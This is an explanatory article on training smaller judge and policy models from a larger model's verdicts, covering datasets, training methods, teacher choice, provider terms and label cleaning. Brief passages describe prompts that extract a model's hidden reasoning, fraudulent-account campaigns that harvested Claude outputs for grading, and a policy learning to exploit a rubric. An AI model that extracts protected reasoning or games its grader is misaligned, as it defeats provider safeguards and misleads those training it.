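# Distilling a larger AI model's judgements into a smaller model

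## What it means to distil a model's judgements

A large language model can judge one or more answers to a question by awarding a score, choosing the better answer or writing a critique. Developers can use these judgements to train a smaller model. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher).

For example, to build the *UltraFeedback* dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took nearly 64,000 prompts, collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the answers. One prompt asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, replied in two sentences, suggesting the morning or afternoon and advising the user to ask a health professional about the dose. LLaMA2-70B-Chat, a model from Meta, gave four numbered suggestions,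 including taking the vitamin with a meal that contains fat, and warned against taking too much. GPT-4 gave Falcon's answer 3 out of 5 for following the instruction and LLaMA2's answer 5. It wrote that Falcon's answer lacked detail and credited LLaMA2's with "considering various factors".

A small model can learn from this record to be either a student judge or a student policy. A student judge learns to give the teacher's verdicts, so it is shown the prompt and both answers and learns to prefer LLaMA2's, as GPT-4 did. A student policy learns to write what the teacher would rate highly, so it is shown only the prompt and learns to write something more like LLaMA2's answer than Falcon's. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a system that chooses actions, and here the actions are words.

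Cui and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to train a smaller judge, UltraRM. It is a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single score. GPT-4 had rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers averaged the four ratings to build preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. They trained UltraRM to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, by a margin that grew with the gap between GPT-4's ratings. UltraRM agreed with human preferences in 66.8% of comparisons, averaged over four datasets, when trained on GPT-4's labels alone, and in 71.0% when human-labelled data was mixed in.

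UltraRM then supplied the reward for training a student policy, UltraLM-13B. The policy wrote answers, UltraRM scored them, and reinforcement learning made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The policy's average win rate against two older OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, which is a reason for caution, but on a sample of 266, human judges gave the policy a similar win rate (64.3%, against GPT-4's 67.3%).

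### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A student judge learns from the teacher's verdicts, often with the critiques that led to them, and a student policy learns from example answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, without a separate reward model. It can work with very little data. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. A larger model judged the answers in pairs, and the researchers kept the pairs on which its two passes agreed. The first DPO run used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes of computing. In 24 blind comparisons on prompts not used in training,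 the new version won 18, lost 2 and tied 4. It also stopped repeating itself, which was the fault the judges had cited most.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a score, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Student judges can also learn this way. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward of one if the verdict matches the label and zero otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such outcome-only rewards as the dominant way to train these judges, and criticizes them for not using any written rationale that came with the label.

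Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the broader practice of replacing the human judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a model's. Developers can train a reward model on these judgements, as in UltraFeedback, or have a judge model score the policy's answers directly during training. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, describes experiments of both kinds.

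### Copying answers and copying judgements

In everyday use, "distillation" usually means fine-tuning a weaker model on a strong model's answers. Nathan Lambert distinguishes this colloquial sense from an older technical one, in which the student matches the teacher's full set of output probabilities (Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*). Copying judgements fits neither sense neatly, because the teacher may never write an answer to the prompt, and the student policy learns from text that other models wrote or that it wrote itself.

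The two kinds of copying differ greatly in how much the teacher contributes per example. The limits below follow from the number of possible verdicts, and the lengths are averages from UltraFeedback.

| What the teacher supplies | How much it is |
|---|---|
| A written answer | about 305 tokens |
| A written critique | about 143 tokens |
| Four scores from 1 to 5 | at most 9.3 bits |
| One score from 1 to 5 | at most 2.3 bits |
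| A choice between two answers | at most 1 bit |

The choices in UltraFeedback's 340,025 preference pairs would fit in a file of about 43 kilobytes, while the answers in the dataset come to roughly 78 million tokens.

In the vitamin D example, GPT-4 preferred LLaMA2's answer to Falcon's, but that single bit doesn't give the reason. LLaMA2's answer was longer, used a numbered list, opened with a friendly greeting, and explained how the body absorbs the vitamin, and the verdict is consistent with a preference for any of these. From verdicts alone, a student needs many pairs in which length and layout vary independently of quality to learn which feature the teacher was rewarding. GPT-4's rationale narrows the possibilities immediately, so a critique can be more useful than the score beside it if the training method uses the critique.

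According to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, supervised learning supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while common reinforcement learning methods supply about one bit per answer, regardless of its length. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the whole run.

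Judgements can still be useful to learn from, even though they contain few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on this puzzle, starts from the observation that reinforcement learning on language models clearly does work. This is probably partly because most of the information in a 305-token answer concerns its particular wording, which the student may not need, whereas a verdict is entirely about quality.

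Judgements also have an advantage over answers because they can be about the student's own work. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares copying answers to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes ends up in situations its training did not cover, and its errors compound. It can also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without the accuracy. Learning from verdicts is more like playing chess without a coach. The player gets feedback on their own moves, but only once per game, and it does not identify the move that lost. On-policy distillation tries to give the student feedback on each step of its own work by using the teacher's probabilities to grade every token of its answer. This requires access to those probabilities, which a file of old verdicts does not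 contain.

A verdict also cannot supply an answer that nobody has written. If all the candidate answers to a prompt are bad, the teacher can only pick the least bad one, and the student policy learns to write answers like it.

### A short history

The technical sense of distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credited earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A large network, or an average of several, was accurate but too slow and expensive to serve to many users, so they trained a small network on the probabilities the large one gave to every possible label. They used these probabilities, which they called soft targets, because even the probabilities of wrong labels are informative. For example, a large network may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many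 times greater than the chance of its being a carrot.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that on a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gave each digit. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It could then learn what a 3 looks like only from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. After the researchers corrected its overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

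When a teacher model judges which of two answers is better, it produces the label "B" whether it gives B a 95% chance of being better or a 55% chance. Whoever trains the student can pass on this difference only if they have the teacher's probabilities.

Distilling a language model's judgements into another model took its present form in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers showed a model pairs of answers to harmful prompts and asked which answer better satisfied a written principle, drawn from a short list they called a constitution. They "distilled" these verdicts into a preference model, also called a reward model, and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They called the procedure RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but a model supplied all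 the labels for harmlessness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness. One motive was to be able to change the training objective quickly, without collecting a new round of human labels. The aim was self-improvement more than compression, so the teacher did not have to be much larger than the student.

UltraFeedback followed in 2023 and brought the method to open models, with a commercial model as the teacher. Lambert dates models' ability to judge reliably to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and credits UltraFeedback with starting the wide use of DPO. In other projects of the period, the student judge was itself the end product. JudgeLM, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on a stronger model's verdicts, and *SRR-Judge* (2026) reports that it reached high agreement with both the teacher and people. UltraFeedback has stayed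 in use longer than the models it was built from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways to choose which answers to compare, still uses the 2023 pairs as a baseline.

### Why developers do it

AI feedback is now the default source of preference labels, according to Lambert, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Researchers often study dedicated student judges, but few published training recipes use them, because the strongest general models already judge well.

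Cost is a major reason to distil a model's judgements. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and one from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent. At those prices, labelling as many pairs as UltraFeedback contains would cost at least $340,000 with people and under $3,400 with a model. A student judge lowers the cost further, which matters when there are many answers to grade. The reinforcement learning run behind UltraLM sampled about 41,000 answers, all of which needed a score, and larger runs sample millions. A small judge also returns each score faster. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on judging websites by using them, notes that a reward model with enough training data from its own domain can be more accurate than a general off-the-shelf model, and cheaper to run.

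Privacy is another reason to distil, since using a proprietary model often means sending sensitive data to someone else's servers (Xu, Li and colleagues, *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2024). A hospital that wants to grade summaries of patient records may prefer a judge that runs on its own machines. Companies that build large models routinely use this kind of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it legitimate in general but objects to a rival's covert use of Claude models as graders.

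Teacher models can also become unavailable. In a note added to *On-Policy Distillation* in June 2026, Thinking Machines reported that it had retired the article's teacher, Qwen3-32B, from its training service. Its weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can still run it. But when a company withdraws a closed model, users keep only the judgements they have saved, and a student trained on those judgements may be the closest substitute they have for the old model.

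The quality of the result depends partly on what the student learns from the teacher. The student may learn to recognise quality, or it may learn only the habits that go with high scores. It also tends to learn the teacher's mistakes. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but the student learns a consistent mistake as if it were part of the task.

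Distillation can also lose detail from the teacher's judgements. UltraRM turns four ratings and their written rationales into one number, and a smaller model may be unable to make the distinctions the teacher drew even when the labels preserve them.

A student trained on a teacher's ratings could, at least in principle, learn to write better than the teacher. GPT-4's own answer to the vitamin D question was among the four it rated. It gave itself a 4, and gave a 5 to both LLaMA2 and UltraLM-13B, a far smaller model. A student trained to copy GPT-4's answers would therefore have learned from the one GPT-4 ranked third. But the UltraLM-13B answer also suggested, citing only "some research", that one large dose every week or few weeks may work better, and the rating for instruction-following did not take into account whether that was true.

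## Choosing the teacher: live API, open weights or old labels

A builder can buy training judgements through a company's API (which lets a program send prompts and receive answers), run an open-weight model on their own machines, or use labels that someone else has collected. Many of the strongest judges are available only through an API. The drawbacks of using an API tend to appear later, when the builder wants to know why the teacher preferred an answer or needs the same teacher a year later.

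| | Model behind an API | Open-weight model | Archived labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builder sees | Usually text only: the verdict, a critique, perhaps a summary of the reasoning | The verdict, the full reasoning and the probability of every token | Whatever the collectors saved |
| New questions | Possible while access lasts | Always possible | Impossible |
| Changes to the judge | Possible, sometimes without notice | None, if the builder keeps the file | None |
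| Remedy for a bad label | Ask again | Ask again, or look at the probabilities | Drop it, or ask a different judge |

### Models behind an API

Strong models now often reason at length before they answer, and some providers hide that reasoning. OpenAI's API shows customers only a summary, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement that OpenAI published in November 2026. In an experiment described in the same report, OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and others on summaries of that reasoning and the final answers. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did not test judging, but the result probably carries over to some extent, because a judge uses its reasoning to weigh one feature of an answer against another.

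Asking the model to reveal its reasoning rarely works now either. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer can still request a written critique with each verdict. The critique is useful training text, but it may not match the reasoning behind the verdict.

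Providers also change their models. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company update its services periodically, but it must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what they can do. The customer then has five business days to give notice if it wants to leave. A shift in how strictly a model grades essays would probably not count as such a reduction, so the customer might never hear of it, and a dataset could mix verdicts from two versions of the model. One cheap safeguard is to have the teacher judge the same few hundred pairs at the start and again with every new batch. If the new verdicts differ from the first ones by more than two same-day runs differed from each other, the teacher has probably changed.

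A provider can end access altogether. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired, and proposed a shutoff date of November 12, 76 days later. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. A labelling project could finish a batch in that time but might struggle to find and check a new teacher. Smaller customers may get less warning, since the standard agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer who breaks its terms, without prior notice where that is reasonably necessary. OpenAI also deletes a customer's inputs and outputs within thirty days of the contract's end, with some exceptions, so builders should store every verdict themselves, along with the exact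 prompt, the date and the model's full version name.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. The builder can keep the file indefinitely and ask the same model new questions years later. They can read the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B", which gives a graded label instead of a single choice without extra computation. They can also save the model's full reasoning and train a student on it.

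An open-weights teacher requires hardware to run it and often involves some loss of quality, which depends heavily on the model's size. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models from the Qwen3 family on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known verdicts. On the "Chat Hard" category, where the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one, the model with 4 billion parameters chose correctly 78.8% of the time when it reasoned first. The 0.6-billion model scored 46.6%, which is worse than chance. Larger open models should do better, but a builder would need to measure this on their own task.

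### Archived labels

UltraFeedback is an example of a dataset whose old labels remain in use. Other people have found several faults in the dataset since its release, and *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on learning from unreliable preferences, still uses a popular version of it with GPT-4's 2023 labels as provided.

The most obvious one concerns the overall score that accompanies each critique. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the chosen answers by score and found some with the top mark of 10 but a "highly negative" critique. It quickly identified hundreds of cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 suspect examples. That is under 1% of the roughly 256,000 answers in the dataset, but the preference pairs are affected more, because a false 10 beats almost any correct score and so puts a bad answer in the "chosen" position. If each case belongs to a different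 prompt, about 3% of prompts are affected. Argilla could catch the error only because the dataset had kept the critiques with the scores. It then rebuilt the pairs from GPT-4's four separate ratings.

UltraFeedback also contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A student trained on those prompts may do well on the test because it has seen the questions. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a list of curated datasets, includes a version without those prompts. Several versions of UltraFeedback therefore exist, and anyone who uses it needs to know which one they have.

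The judgements themselves can also be faulty. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that GPT-4 often gave two answers identical scores, and that people agreed with its preferences only 59–68% of the time. The researchers trained a separate reward model, which agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's preferences. When they removed the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the original label, from UltraFeedback and other datasets, students based on Llama and Qwen models improved on almost all benchmarks. This suggests that the removed pairs were doing more harm than good, although some of their labels may have been right, since the filter would also remove pairs of answers that were close in quality.

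How strongly GPT-4 prefers one response to another is uncertain too, which matters for a method like UltraRM's that relies on the gaps between scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) showed GPT-4.1 two preference pairs at a time and asked which preference was stronger. When ties were excluded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by UltraFeedback's score gaps 75.4% of the time.

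An archive of labels also preserves its makers' criteria for a good answer. UltraFeedback's four criteria do not include safety. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 of its pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the chosen-versus-rejected labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, trained to recognise safe answers, agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but measurably below chance. A builder with a live teacher could add a safety criterion and relabel the data, but a student trained on the archive learns the trade-off in the labels GPT-4 produced under its 2023 instructions.

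These faults also differ from the random errors that researchers use to test their methods. *PLC-DPO*, for example, randomly swaps the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs. By contrast, a false 10 always promotes a bad answer, and a missing criterion pushes every affected label in the same direction.

The archive's prompts and answers are often more useful than its verdicts, because a new teacher can judge them again. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested different judges, prompts and scoring methods, then collected new comparisons in this way from a large current model. Judging the answers again doesn't update them, however, and UltraFeedback's came from 2023 models.

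### Checking a teacher before buying labels

A builder can test a teacher on a few hundred pairs before paying for labels on a few hundred thousand. The test pairs should come from the domain where the student will be used, because a model that ranks chat answers well may be poor at ranking legal summaries.

People should label these pairs first, with more than one person labelling each, because human labels also contain many errors. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two well-known sets of human preferences, one for chatbot conversations and one for summaries. The model disagreed with 25% of the labels in the first set and 20% in the second, even though it had been trained on them. Reversing the disputed labels produced better students on both sets. UltraFeedback's disagreement rate of about one in four is therefore not unusual, and a teacher that matches a single human labeller 75%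 of the time may be as good as the labels allow. It is fairer to compare the teacher's rate of agreement with a person to the rate at which two people agree with each other.

With 500 pairs and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is enough to identify a bad teacher but not to tell two similar ones apart. At the prices Lambert gives, three human labels for each pair would cost from $1,500 to more than $15,000. Having a model such as GPT-4o judge every pair six times would cost under $30.

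Those six judgements should be three with the answers in one order and three with the order reversed. A judge that always prefers the first answer will be right half the time, so it can look merely mediocre unless the answers are swapped. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept its verdict after a swap in 83.4% of cases without reasoning and 91.3% with it. On Chat Hard, the figures were 72.8% and 80.0%.

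Repeating a question with the answers in the same order shows how much of the variation is chance. If the verdict changes between identical runs, the teacher's judgement is uncertain. If it changes only when the answers are swapped, the teacher is responding to their position. Repetition does little to improve accuracy, though. Combining several runs of the Qwen3 model without reasoning tripled the computation but raised its accuracy on Chat Hard only from 60.1% to 61.7%, evidently because it repeated most of its mistakes in every run.

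The last part of the check uses hard items with known answers, such as a mathematics problem with one correct solution and one that is well written but wrong. These test whether the teacher can identify correct answers rather than ones that only look correct. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in 77.1% of RewardBench's reasoning items. Giving it a reference answer from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, raised this to 85.7%, and letting it reason for itself raised it to 96.1%. Without that help, the model had evidently often been choosing between solutions to problems it hadn't solved.

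A reference answer does not help every judge. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 51.5% on the same items without one and 50.1% with one, so it apparently could not use a good answer even when it had one. Buying labels for problems near the limit of the teacher's ability is a serious risk, because its verdicts on problems it can't solve come in the same format, and often with the same confidence, as its verdicts on problems it can.

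Agreement figures for larger models vary with the task. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o marked the phrases in an answer that deserved praise or criticism. People agreed with its annotations 82–94% of the time, and fewer than 3% were incorrect. GPT-4.1's 75.4% agreement with UltraFeedback was on a much vaguer question, which of two preferences is stronger, and was measured against another model's scores. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably judge better, especially where a verdict depends on solving the problem. Neither figure can replace a test on the builder's own pairs.

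The check should also use the same instructions as the full labelling run, because a teacher that fails with one prompt may pass with another. On safety items, a detailed rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to 87.7%.

### What the providers' terms allow

A provider's terms may still rule out a teacher that passes all these tests. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement, for example, gives customers ownership of the outputs but forbids using them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune models through OpenAI's own service, and they may build models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they do not distribute those models or offer them commercially to others.

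A student judge that grades answers inside one company seems to fit the second exception. If the company publishes the judge's weights or sells access to it, the exception no longer applies, and permission depends on whether the judge competes with OpenAI. A student policy writes text, so it falls outside the classifier exception. The agreement does not define "compete", nor does it address the common practice of using a permitted judge to supply the reward for training a policy. A builder who plans to do this needs a written answer from OpenAI.

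The wording may also have changed, since a newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded only a change to the page's header in May. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that uses a model within its own features doesn't need this approval, but a builder who buys judgements through a reseller should check that the reseller has it.

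Anthropic's commercial terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without its express approval. The clause makes no exception for classifiers. Google's Gemini API terms have contained a similar ban on developing competing models. Licences for open-weight models vary. Qwen3 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict training other models on the model's outputs.

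### The distillation disputes of 2026

These clauses became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and said that some were rubric-based grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement ...", but did not say how many. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, which relied on account and network records that outsiders cannot examine.

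OpenAI made similar complaints. In the same month it sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. On November 20 it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which argues that the practice is a safety problem because a copied model can acquire dangerous skills, such as writing malware, without the original's safeguards. OpenAI reported closing thousands of accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks, according to 新智元. It also called on Congress to legislate. By then, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence suggesting that the company's new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%.

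Critics say that distillation is a standard technique and that the companies are protecting their market. Anthropic accepts that the technique is standard, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treated AI developers' complaints of data theft with open irony. O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning, arguing that customers pay for it and need it to notice when an automated system is going wrong. The safety argument is also weaker for judgements than for answers, since a score on an essay reveals little that could help anyone write malware. But someone can use the same grading service to train a model in any skill the judge can assess, including dangerous ones.

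A large labelling job can look like an attack, so the dispute matters to ordinary builders too. Anthropic lists the signs of an attack as very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content useful for training. UltraFeedback's ratings covered about 256,000 answers, more than the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, and used the same few grading instructions throughout. Anyone planning a similar project with a closed model should get the provider's permission first, or choose an open-weight teacher whose licence already gives it.

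## Collecting the judgements

With a teacher chosen, the builder has to decide what to ask it and which answers to show it.

### What to ask for

| Form of judgement | What it keeps | What it discards | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which one is better | By how much, and why | Text |
| Single score | A rough level of quality | Small differences, doubt and reasons | Text |
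| Probabilities over all the scores | Small differences and doubt | Reasons | Open weights, or an API that returns probabilities |
| Critique | Reasons | How much each reason counted | Text |
| Rubric written for the prompt | Which requirements the answer met | Anything the rubric leaves out | Text |
| Teacher's token probabilities on the student's text | Feedback on every token | Whether the whole answer is good | In practice, open weights |

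Suppose a teacher scores two answers out of 10, and the builder can see the probability it gives to each score. For the first answer, the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For the second, they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a builder who records only that score has a tie. The expected score, which weights each score by its probability, separates them:

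- First answer: 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.9
- Second answer: 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.3

The teacher's expected score is 0.4 points higher for the second answer, but the single score does not show this. A builder who sees only the teacher's text can estimate the expected scores by asking for a score repeatedly and averaging the results, but needs about 23 scores per answer for a gap of this size to reach twice its standard error.

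Expected scores also match human preferences better than the most likely scores do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test, and the expected scores were more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without explaining its scores, using expected scores raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Most of the difference came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected scores favoured the right answer in 72% of those. Scoring out of 99 instead of 9 did not reduce the ties between most likely scores.

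No rating scale is best for every judge and dataset. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale performed best on at least one. A builder can try two or three scales on the human-labelled pairs used to check the teacher.

A teacher asked to reason before scoring tends to settle on one score as it reasons. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell by more than half when it gave an explanation first, and that expected scores were usually more accurate without the explanation. Jayarao and colleagues, however, found that reasoning helped Qwen3 a great deal. The results probably differ because Qwen3 is trained for long reasoning, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked ordinary chat models for a brief explanation. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the reasoning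 is probably worth more than the spread it removes.

Access to these probabilities has become less certain. GPT-4o's API returned them for the score the model wrote, but in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them with reasoning switched off, but not when also forcing the output into a fixed format. Both threads concern older models, so a builder should test the current one before planning to use its probabilities.

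The builder can collect a critique from the teacher's text output alone, and the critique can reveal a faulty score, as it did in UltraFeedback. If the teacher writes the critique first, the critique influences the score. If the teacher gives the score first, the builder can read the full probabilities over the possible scores, but the teacher then uses the critique to justify whichever score it happened to write.

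A rubric written for the prompt breaks the judgement into separate checks. For the vitamin D question, these might be whether the answer recommends taking the vitamin with fat, warns against taking too much, and advises asking a professional about the dose. LLaMA2's answer would pass the first two checks and Falcon's only the third. The builder can reuse the rubric on new answers, even with a cheaper judge. But no item in this rubric covers UltraLM's doubtful advice about taking one large dose every few weeks. A policy can also learn to exploit a rubric.

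### The teacher's probabilities on the student's text

On-policy distillation collects a different kind of feedback, a score for every token of the student's own answer. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +0.7.

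The builder can also collect the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each step, but *DIAL-OPD* (2026) points out that these take a lot of bandwidth and storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 305-token answer would need about 46 million numbers instead of 305. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise that compares the two models only on the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities.

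A closed API that returns probabilities usually does so only for text the model has just written, so this method generally needs open weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which the teacher runs on a separate server and scores each finished answer. The simplest versions also need a teacher and student that split text into the same tokens, though *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families.

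These numbers measure how closely the student's writing resembles the teacher's, which is only loosely related to quality. A correct answer in an unusual style can score badly, and a mistake gets a good score if the teacher would make it too.

### Whose answers to judge

The answers being judged can come from the student, other models or the teacher. A student usually learns most from judgements on answers like its own. If another model wrote the rejected answer, training may discourage a mistake the student never makes. If the chosen answer is very unlike anything the student would write, the student may not learn the preference at all. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) suggests first using supervised fine-tuning to make such answers more likely. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes the same mismatch in students trained to copy the teacher's text.

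*CroCo* (2026), a paper on multilingual training, tested this with DPO. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. The quality of aya-3B's answers probably doesn't fully explain this, since aya-3B did well when it trained on them itself.

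Student judges show a similar pattern. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. Some pairs came from the small policy that the reward models would later train, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. A stronger reward model supplied all the labels.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
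|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

An even mixture gained 5.3 points on the policy's answers and lost only 0.4 on the others. A builder who tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the reward model that was worst at judging the policy's answers. This is a serious limitation of archived labels, because they almost never cover the new student's answers.

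A weak student is an exception, because its own answers may all be poor. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, using the same small judge for all the labels. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers and to 27.7% with UltraFeedback's. Zephyr-7B rose from 8.1% to 13.7% with its own answers and to 20.8% with UltraFeedback's. After that first round on UltraFeedback, a second round raised Zephyr to 33.3% with its own answers and to 23.8% with more of UltraFeedback's. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, got slightly worse when it started with its own answers. The researchers think a model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and then good examples close to its own writing.

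The quality of the chosen answer also matters. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) paired UltraFeedback prompts with answers of five quality levels. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from low to best raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best one, changing the rejected answer kept the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%. Using the student's own answers in 10% of the data added 4.9 points when the chosen answers were good and 1.9 when they were poor.

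The teacher's own answers are useful candidates, especially when the student rarely writes a good one, but they should not be labelled better automatically. *DCRM* (2025) describes datasets that always label the stronger model's answer as the better one, without judging each pair. A student judge trained on such pairs can match the labels by recognising which model wrote each answer.

### Cleaning the labels

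A builder should show the teacher each pair of answers in both orders and decide what to do when the verdicts conflict. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. A builder who has only the verdicts can drop the pair or call it a tie. A builder who has the probabilities can average them, which gives A 65%. When Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, allowing it to declare ties, its accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1%, compared with 56.7% when they combined the final verdicts.

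Forcing a choice also worked slightly better than offering a tie. The same model scored 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with a tie as the third, and 70.0% with five options from "much better" to "much worse".

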